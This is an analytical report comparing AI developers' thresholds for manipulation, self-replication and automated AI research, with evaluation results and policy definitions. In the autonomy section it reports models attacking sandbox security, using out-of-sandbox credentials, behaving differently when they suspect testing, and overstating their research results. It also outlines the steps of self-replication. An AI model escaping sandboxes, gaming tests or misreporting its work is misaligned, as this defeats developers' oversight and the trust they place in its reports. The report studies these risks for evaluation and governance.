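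The effect of a 10-point average shift on an election depends heavily on how many voters were close to undecided, which the average doesn't show. If every voter's rating of a candidate rose from 20 to 30, nobody would cross the midpoint. If they had all started at 45, the same shift would move everyone across it. A 10-point shift therefore doesn't mean that 10 voters in every hundred switch sides.

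### From a change of opinion to severe harm

None of these experiments measures the "additional expected harm at severe scale" in Google's CCL. To work out that harm from the results, a developer has to estimate how long the change lasts, how much other influences offset it, how many people have the conversation, and how many act on it. The developer must then judge how much damage would follow.

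In the close election described earlier, a group needs about 1.7 million conversations to make 50,000 of ten million voters switch. If these take place a month before the vote and 40% of the effect lasts, the group needs about 4.2 million conversations, with 42% of the electorate. If only one voter in twenty agrees to talk, the group gets 500,000 conversations with the same model. These produce 15,000 switches at first, of which 6,000 last until polling day, far short of the 50,000 needed.

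The 40% in this example is close to the best available measurement. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36–42% of the original effect remained. OpenAI's 2024 voice test found almost no effect after a week, but its conversations were also less persuasive to begin with. How much duration matters depends on the harm, since a bank run, for example, can happen even if people hold a belief for only a few hours.

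There is much less evidence about exposure. Participants in these studies were paid to talk with a model, and Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges. A political group would have to persuade strangers to start and continue a conversation, and the experiments don't show how many would. The company that runs a popular chatbot, or someone who gained control of its instructions, would already have users. Non-explicit steering resembles that case, since the hidden instructions may only state a goal and look harmless. The same model could therefore pose very different risks depending on who controls it.

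People who confide in a chatbot over months could also have deeper exposure than participants in any of the experiments. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship, romance and mental health as settings that still need study. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and models that can act as agents.

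Studies provide some evidence about how people act, but only when the stakes are low. Compared with the cards, the model in the policy studies raised the share of initially opposed people who changed sides by 14 to 18 percentage points. Among all participants, it raised petition signing by 5 to 7 points and donations by less than 3. These figures suggest that a test of opinions alone would overstate the effect on behaviour. They don't show what people would do with their life savings or their vote. Experimenters can ask people how they intend to vote but can't observe a secret ballot.

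The number of people a model would have to manipulate varies enormously between harms. A fraud that cost each victim $1,000 would need 200 million victims to reach the $200 billion used earlier as an example of severe harm. Manipulating one central banker in a single conversation might do more damage. Average effects among thousands of volunteers help estimate the damage from such a fraud, but they are very weak evidence of whether a model could deceive a particular official who has advisers and is on guard.

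Experiments probably leave out counter-persuasion more completely than any other step. A participant hears from one model and then answers questions, while a voter hears from both campaigns, the news media, friends and family. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on traditional campaigning in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero, partly because early effects had usually faded by election day. AI conversations may persuade better than leaflets and short canvassing visits, but those results are a good reason not to assume that a laboratory effect would hold on polling day. Opposing models could also cancel each other out, unless only one side has a good model or a large audience.

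The final estimate, of how harmful the outcome would be, depends on judgement. Google says in its Gemini 3 Pro report that it focused on the high-risk areas its own experts considered least remote. Errors in the earlier steps carry through to this estimate, which makes it hard to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

### What influence operations have achieved

Records of real influence operations offer a partial check on these estimates. OpenAI's report *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) described five that it had stopped on its own services, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The operators used its models to write comments and articles, translate them, and make their accounts look more popular than they were. OpenAI rated none of the five above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays within one community on one platform) to 6 (activity that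 provokes a policy response or violence). By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, including some that carried out cyberattacks, and still saw no sign that AI had helped any of them build a viral audience.

These campaigns produced fluent text cheaply but reached few real readers, which fits the idea that exposure is a major obstacle. But the evidence covers only operations that OpenAI detected, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. The operators mostly produced posts and articles, and did not hold long conversations with their targets. Google's CCL concerns interactions with a model, and Akbulut and colleagues explicitly excluded the use of models to write propaganda. The weak results of 2024 are therefore better evidence about AI-written propaganda than about the conversations that Google's threshold covers.

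## How is autonomy tested, and has any model reached the threshold?

Computers can grade many tests of autonomy, so testers can run hundreds of attempts without recruiting volunteers. They rely on three kinds of evidence: scores on benchmark tasks, scores on the separate skills a model would need to replicate itself, and a developer's records of how fast its own research is moving.

By late November 2026, two developers had reported reaching a threshold for AI research. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, and Anthropic said it had met its threshold because of the progress it expected from future models. OpenAI had also rated models Critical, but only for cyberattacks.

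### How long a task can a model complete?

METR calculates a model's time horizon from more than a hundred tasks. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then gives the model six attempts at each task, looks for runs in which the model cheated, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The curve has this form:

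p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person takes, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a time horizon of 16 hours would complete about 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 9% of 160-hour tasks. A model with a long time horizon can therefore still fail fairly often at short tasks. This matters for replication because a single mistake could expose a model that is trying to go unnoticed.

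Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR hires don't know the project in advance, so they probably take longer than an employee who works on it every day. A two-hour task in METR's tests is one that a new contractor could do in two hours. Models also do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. Both limits matter for AI research, where staff know their code well and often have to decide for themselves what counts as a good result.

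METR added its warning about time horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In January, METR (2026) had already noted that its suite contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. When a model succeeds at almost everything, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to one half is longer than most of the tasks METR has timed, and a few failures can change that estimate a lot. By mid-August, METR had not added a result for a newer model.

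The growth rate of time horizons is also uncertain. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interprets METR's January update as showing tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. If the best model had a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, the best model in December would reach about 32 hours on the slower trend and 61 hours on the faster one, and METR can't determine from its tasks which is closer to the truth.

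Anthropic has an internal benchmark of longer research tasks, representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Claude Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of them, according to METR's report on the model, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. This result can't be converted into a time horizon, which requires a range of tasks with measured human times, but it suggests that the 16-hour limit is due more to METR's tasks than to the models' abilities.

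### The skills needed for replication

Testers test the steps of replication separately in closed environments because they can't release a model onto the internet to see whether it survives. RepliBench, published in April 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a protected system, installing the copy on new hardware, and keeping it running.

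The institute wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating by itself.

Allowing ten attempts makes this a lenient standard. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Replication also requires every step to work. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each of four steps and can't retry, it completes all four about 6% of the time. In practice it could often retry, but some mistakes, such as setting off an alarm in a data centre, might end the attempt.

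The institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than the models in those tests, especially at breaking into computers, which is one way to obtain hardware or another model's weights.

No developer has a binding threshold for replication in its main framework, so none has to announce whether its models can replicate themselves. But OpenAI considers part of this risk under self-improvement. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI discusses the possibility that AI agents doing research could obtain credentials or model weights and run without authorisation.

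Some recent tests measure whether a model tries to break out rather than whether it could. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running a model). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

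These low rates are encouraging, but they aren't evidence that the models lack the ability. Astra is better at hacking than Sol. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

### Can models do AI research?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results, so a company that relied on such reports could overestimate its progress. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully solve the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their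 scores are weak evidence that they could invent one.

Epoch's result concerns a single method, and a model can be very useful to researchers without having original ideas. OpenAI's tests focus on more routine work, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five of them.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days | Share of bugs solved |
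| KernelGen 1P | Write small, fast programs for OpenAI's own chips | Correct results and speed relative to a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model on one chip | Share of the training time removed |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small existing model at a set task, with one chip and five hours | How much of the gap to a professionally trained version it closes |
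| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 problems from machine learning competitions and similar sources | Rank among strong reference solutions |

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test (32 of 41 bugs). OpenAI said this was below the score it treats as a sign of High capability. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of NanoGPT. The best human solution to that task cuts training time by 72.38%, making training about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI cautioned that success on such a small model doesn't show that Astra could design and run the training of a frontier model.

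About eleven weeks later, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement. It was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released publicly. A companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach High. Mowshowitz describes the rise in the NanoGPT score as a huge jump. He thinks the five tests don't give a good enough picture by themselves, but do when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

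That experience matters because the tests don't show how much a model helps the researchers. They show only that it can do several of the jobs of an engineering assistant, OpenAI's yardstick for High.

OpenAI also appears to have made this finding without an outside check. The GPT-6 Astra card includes an external evaluation of cyberattack skills but none of self-improvement. Mowshowitz's account of the GPT-6.2 card mentions outside testers only for biology and cyberattacks.

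### How fast is research moving inside the companies?

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

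The steady index is evidence that Google was below its acceleration level, which requires progress to be substantially faster than in the past. Google also didn't include AI research among the capabilities for which it could not rule out that Argon was approaching a threshold. But a steady index doesn't prove that AI contributed little, because progress might have slowed without it.

In an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October finding, unless AI's contribution grew quickly in between or had mostly kept progress from slowing.

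Anthropic's first evidence for a speed-up came from surveys and counts of code. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate of the productivity gain from Mythos Preview was fourfold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower, and that the company called the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued (2026) that the code figure was still informative. It implied that researchers' total output had more than doubled, under standard economic assumptions and if each line of code was as good as before. Others at METR disagreed. The assumption about quality is also questionable, since Anthropic had judged Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

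METR (2026), an outside review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, had already criticised how the company used its surveys. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and it recommended a bigger sample and more detailed response options. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before it could fully automate it.

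METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. It no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence, but it repeated the objection about acceleration. Within months, acceleration had become the central question.

METR then studied that question from inside the company. Between 12 August and 29 October, its researchers interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

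That range is wider than the statistical interval around the 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores. METR also had doubts because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of that speedup, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old pace. AI would then be speeding up research by a factor of about 1.6. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers, not from working alone.

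The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by including newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no lasting change in pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

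In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

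Cotra and Denain's sevenfold estimate for OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 suggests an even larger change. But even if AI had caused all of it, the estimate wouldn't show that OpenAI's fivefold test had been met, because that test concerns whole generations of improvement. The step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's example of a generation, came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

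The rate at which loss falls doesn't directly measure research speed either. As loss gets lower, each further reduction usually requires a larger increase in computing power or better algorithms, so a sevenfold faster fall could reflect more than seven times as much underlying progress. But it could also bring a much smaller gain in useful abilities, because a model can get better at predicting text without improving as much at research.

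### Anthropic's findings in November 2026

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that it didn't consider the model to have met its AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The finding also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. On 10 November, in an amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold because of expected progress. In an earlier amendment, it had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

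The threshold is twice the earlier pace of progress. Anthropic's best estimate in the system card was 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When it refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results met or exceeded the threshold. Mowshowitz argues that nobody could confidently rule out a doubling from these numbers, and that Anthropic should have treated the model as having reached the threshold.

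He is right that the numbers don't rule out a doubling, but they don't establish one either, since about two-thirds of the refits came out lower. Whether the model counts as having met the threshold therefore depends on the burden of proof. These figures would not be enough if Anthropic had to show that a doubling was unlikely before treating the model as below the threshold, but its finding was reasonable if it had to act only when a doubling was more likely than not.

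Zinner points out that the two findings can both be true, because the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the company's future research. But the threshold also covers expected progress, so a finding about what one existing model has already done addresses only part of the threshold. Days before the second amendment, Ajeya Cotra of METR had concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

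A model would also meet the threshold if it could fully automate Anthropic's AI research. Outside evidence supports the company on this point. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model, and thought it unlikely that this version could automate the whole process. However, METR was uncertain, and Mowshowitz suspects that METR could run only a few tests. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the company Frontier Design also tested the model before release.

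### OpenAI's Critical rating for cyberattacks

OpenAI acted on a similar uncertainty about cyberattack capabilities. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal activities involving Astra if they didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use in which Astra acted as an agent, including during training.

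OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It was the company's first Critical designation in any category. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

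Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

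The outside evidence was less conclusive. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's expert-led tests therefore provide the strongest support for the Critical rating. OpenAI withheld the product names and attack details to protect systems that might still be vulnerable, which makes its finding harder for others to check.

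OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In November, it gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same Critical rating for cyberattacks.

OpenAI classifies this rating under cybersecurity, but it partly concerns autonomy because the model has to work without a person guiding each step. Breaking into computers would also help a model obtain hardware for copies of itself. But the rating doesn't show that Astra can earn money, avoid detection or keep those copies running.

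It also doesn't show how close Astra is to automating AI research. Testers can find out within hours or days whether an attack works, while OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement requires several months of faster progress. OpenAI might therefore recognise a critical level of hacking sooner than a critical level of self-improvement, even if a model reached both at the same time.

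## Do the two kinds of threshold refer to the same harm?

The harms overlap only partly. A model at Google's manipulation threshold would help people cause severe harm by changing what others believe and do. A model at the thresholds for AI research would speed up the development of better models, and severe harm would follow only if someone misused those models or lost control of them. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication is closer to the manipulation threshold because it requires the model itself to be capable of causing severe harm.

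| | Harmful manipulation (Google) | Autonomous replication (OpenAI) | AI research automation (both companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the harm | People who misuse the model | The model, on instruction or on its own initiative | People who misuse later models, or the later models themselves |
| Baseline | A world without generative AI | None stated | Historical rates of progress (Google); OpenAI's research in 2024 (OpenAI) |
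| Path | Conversations change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | The model gathers resources, copies itself and commits crimes | Dangerous abilities arrive faster than people can detect and control them |
| Size | "Severe scale", with no figure | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No amount of harm in the thresholds |
| Speed | Relatively slow, in Google's view | Not stated | Much stronger abilities could arrive in a short time, in Google's view |
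| Reversibility | Society can defend itself, in Google's view | Not stated, but surviving copies could be hard to find | "Potentially irremediable" (OpenAI); possibly long-lasting (Google) |

The different baselines alone make the two kinds of threshold hard to compare. A long series of small improvements would count in full towards Google's manipulation threshold. Its AI research threshold uses historical rates as the baseline, and those rates could already include some of the improvements.

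### How much harm is severe?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it addresses many smaller harms elsewhere. The 2023 version used the same dollar figure but gave no number of people, referring only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals".

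OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 sets a much lower bar. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

The lower figures closely follow California's Senate Bill 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI's figure leaves out injuries, so an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would be large enough for California's definition but not for OpenAI's. The difference may not matter in practice, since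 OpenAI also says the document covers catastrophic risks as the state defines them.

Dividing the money by the number of people shows roughly how each document weighs one against the other. The table includes an earlier draft of SB 53, described in a California Assembly committee analysis.

| Document | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
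| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |

The last row uses 2,000 for "thousands" of people and $200 billion for "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Other readings of these phrases give between about $22 million and $450 million per person.

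The drafters probably didn't intend to price a life, since a risk qualifies if it passes either figure. But comparing a financial harm with a lethal one requires assigning a dollar value to each death, and the value chosen can change which harm is larger. Suppose a model spreads a rumour that starts a bank run and destroys $50 billion, while an escaped model causes 1,000 deaths. Valued at $100 million each, the deaths total $100 billion and outweigh the bank run, but at $20 million each they total $20 billion and don't. Both harms exceed California's figures, but neither is severe under the Preparedness Framework.

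The two definitions also cover different losses. If a model shut down a port for a month, the lost trade and wages would be economic damage under the Preparedness Framework. California's definition covers only damage to or loss of property, including intangible property.

California's law requires a single incident but doesn't define the term. If a model defrauded slightly more than a million people of $1,000 each, the total would pass $1 billion, but it's unclear whether this would be one incident or a million. Harm from manipulation typically builds up slowly across many victims, so the requirement may exclude more of it than of other harms. The Preparedness Framework has no such requirement, and OpenAI's definition of replication explicitly adds a model's crimes together.

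Google distinguishes "severe" harm from "significant but not severe" harm but gives no figure for either, so a reader can't tell which level 50 deaths would fall under, or even 2,000. If Google used California's figure of $1 billion, a fraud costing each victim $1,000 would count as severe at about a million victims, instead of the 200 million needed at $200 billion. A model could be persuasive enough to carry out the smaller fraud but far from capable of the larger one.

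### How would a lost election count?

Under California's law, it mostly wouldn't. The statute in AGORA requires the harm to come from a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
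- evading the control of its developer or user.

A political group that uses a model to talk to voters does none of these, however the election turns out. But the law covers a model that commits fraud on its own, because theft includes theft by false pretense. Whether the same persuasive skill falls within the definition therefore depends on who uses it and for what purpose.

California requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody gets hurt. The requirement applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law has no equivalent requirement for a model that deceives the public. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions each year, but the definition of catastrophic risk isn't one of them.

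To measure the harm from a manipulated election in deaths or dollars, a developer would have to estimate the election's consequences. Suppose manipulation installs a government that is one percentage point more likely than its rival to start a war that kills 100,000 people. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths. It would be 100 deaths if the difference were a tenth of a point, and 5,000 if it were five points. Nobody can estimate an election's effect on the chance of war that precisely.

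Counting only deaths is also a problem in principle, because it leaves out much of what people object to in a stolen election. If the candidate who lost because of the manipulation had been more likely to start a war, the stolen election would count as a benefit, even though voters had lost their right to choose.

One alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to prevent the manipulation. If ten million voters would each pay $500, the harm comes to $5 billion, which is five times California's amount but far less than OpenAI's hundreds of billions. But people's answers may not reliably predict what they would really pay, and rich voters can offer more than poor ones for the same right.

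The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) avoids the conversion. It tells companies to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Its examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power, and it doesn't require either to cause a certain number of deaths. A stolen election can therefore count as a serious harm in itself, but companies still have no way to decide whether it is worse than an attack that kills 500 people.

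In its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomed the Code's explicit references to democratic processes and harmful manipulation but found the AI Act weaker on elections. The Act treats certain AI systems as high-risk only if somebody intends them to influence elections, and that intent is difficult to prove for a system with many other uses.

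The definition of systemic risk in OpenAI's governance document could cover election interference, because it includes the 50 deaths and $1 billion but isn't limited to them. But OpenAI doesn't say how much damage to an election or an institution would qualify.

Damage to institutions is even harder to count because it may not happen on any particular date. Over several elections, a country's voters might increasingly doubt what they read and whom they are talking to. Each election could be valid, and no single conversation would matter much, but people might eventually stop accepting the results. The harm would appear later, perhaps as unrest or as a government that can't raise taxes, and AI would be only one of its causes.

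### Does faster AI research cause harm by itself?

Google sets all its CCLs by analyzing how a model could cause severe harm, but only some of their definitions mention harm. The manipulation CCL requires expected harm, while the acceleration CCL requires only that people have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially.

If Google's researchers doubled their pace and used the extra time to make models cheaper and better at diagnosing disease, Google would have reached the acceleration level even if nobody was worse off. But a model can't reach the manipulation level unless it is expected to do severe harm, however persuasive it is.

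Google justifies the acceleration level by the harm that could follow. It describes AI research capability as a possible "cross-cutting risk factor" for several paths to severe harm, through misuse, misaligned models or wider changes in society. Google also warns that if the company manages the capability badly, society could become less able to handle AI risks in general.

If AI speeds up research, a model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus could arrive in 2028 instead of 2030, before its developer has finished the safeguards. Someone might then use the model to make the virus, and people would die. Explaining those deaths requires the threat model for biological weapons, which describes who would want to make a virus, where they now fail and how the model would help them. Without that threat model, the example shows only that a more capable model would arrive sooner.

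The same is true of the other paths. Faster research might produce a model that escapes human control, but a developer still has to explain what the escaped model would do. An enabling capability makes other dangers more likely or brings them sooner, but it isn't tied to a particular harm until a developer explains what it would lead to.

OpenAI takes a similar view. At the Critical level of self-improvement, it is concerned that oversight would fall behind. At the High level, it names no harm, only a milestone for its own preparations. OpenAI says that some of its Research Categories "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. Self-improvement partly fits that description, but OpenAI made it a Tracked Category.

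The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also treats the two capabilities differently. It lists both the ability to manipulate and the ability to automate AI research as possible sources of risk. It also names harmful manipulation as a risk that every signatory must assess, but it names no corresponding risk for automated research, which it includes mainly as one way that people might lose control of a model.

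The distinction isn't absolute, since manipulation can enable other harms too. A model that is good at deceiving people can help a hacker get a password, and a government that won through manipulation might abolish the agency that oversees AI. Hacking can also both cause harm directly and enable other harms. OpenAI warns that a model able to break through its sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage "all other risks". AI research differs in that nearly all of its harm would come through other dangers, while manipulation can also do serious damage directly, by emptying bank accounts or inciting a massacre.

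### Counting the rise in other risks

There is a good reply to the claim that faster research can't be compared with manipulation because it has no harm of its own. Its harm is the amount by which it raises all the others. If H is the expected harm from one danger, a developer can estimate H for every danger at the normal pace of research and at the faster pace, and add up the differences:

harm from acceleration = sum over all dangers of (H at the faster pace − H at the normal pace)

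Suppose that over ten years, at the normal pace, a developer expects 2,000 deaths from biological weapons, 500 from cyberattacks and 1,500 from loss of control. At the faster pace, it expects 3,000, 600 and 4,000. The totals are 4,000 and 7,600, so the harm from acceleration is 3,600 expected deaths. These figures are invented, but the result is in the same unit as an estimate of direct harm.

The reply works in principle, and it matches how people treat other enabling conditions. Drunk driving, for example, matters because it makes crashes more likely. But drunk driving is common enough for researchers to compare crash rates with and without it, while nobody has observed a decade of AI research at both paces.

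The result also depends on how much defences speed up. Suppose a dangerous model would cause 300 expected deaths a year until defences are ready in 2032. If faster research brings the model forward from 2031 to 2029, it adds two years of exposure and 600 expected deaths. If the same research also brings the defences forward from 2032 to 2030, people are still exposed for one year, so acceleration adds no expected deaths. If it brings the defences forward by more than two years, acceleration saves lives. A developer would therefore have to forecast the pace of vaccine development and software repair as well as the pace of AI.

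Manipulation is one of the dangers that faster AI research could increase, by producing more persuasive models sooner. The total for AI research would then include some of the harm from manipulation. A company can compare the two totals if it keeps this overlap in mind, but adding them would count some harm twice.

The sum also leaves out any danger that nobody has described. This omission is especially serious for AI research, where Google worries that automation could quickly lead to capabilities "much more powerful" than those in its other CCLs. The worst consequences might come from abilities that have no threat model yet. Any number assigned to them would be little more than a guess, and it might be larger than all the other items combined.

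### How Google's security levels rank the harms

Google recommends a security level for each CCL, which is the closest thing in its framework to a ranking. The levels describe how well a developer should protect a model's weights, since anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards and use the model freely. Google recommends level 2+ for manipulation, level 3 for accelerating AI research and level 4 for automating it.

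Google intends level 2+ to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This level may involve background checks and a security team that looks for intruders around the clock. Level 3 may add measures that stop anyone from gaining access alone, and level 4 may add further isolation of the weights and stronger security at data centres.

Google gives two reasons for not recommending stricter security for manipulation: the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and the viability of social defences against large-scale misuse. It presumably means that a propaganda campaign takes time, during which journalists can expose it and the public can learn to be suspicious. Google thinks these factors count against security measures that would substantially slow innovation.

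For AI research, Google emphasises what someone could do with a stolen model. At the acceleration level, a thief could develop still more powerful models faster, with possibly long-lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. At the automation level, a thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far greater capabilities, which Google says could be catastrophic without an effective defence. Google therefore accepts that security at this level may substantially slow innovation.

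These reasons suggest that Google considers the theft of an automated AI researcher much worse than the theft of a highly manipulative model. Google DeepMind (2025) says the framework is designed to address risks in proportion to their severity, which supports this reading.

But the levels don't measure severity alone. Google also recommends level 2+ for models that could help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, although it says a leak of such a model could be highly damaging. It stops at 2+ because the people such a model would help most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. Manipulation and biological weapons have the same level for different reasons, so the shared level doesn't imply that Google considers them equally harmful.

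The recommended security level for acceleration depends on how useful stolen weights would be, as well as on the size of the harm. Google expects faster research to come from models built into a company's working methods, so a thief would gain less from the weights alone. This lowers the recommended level without making the acceleration less dangerous. Google may also lower a recommendation if other public models have similar abilities and weaker security.

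Google's claim that manipulation causes harm more slowly is reasonable for most political campaigns, but a bank run can be over in a day. Slower harm helps only if people use the extra time to respond, and Mowshowitz doubts they would if a model had convinced them that nothing was wrong. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* treats speed and reversibility as separate considerations, and a slow harm can still be very hard to undo.

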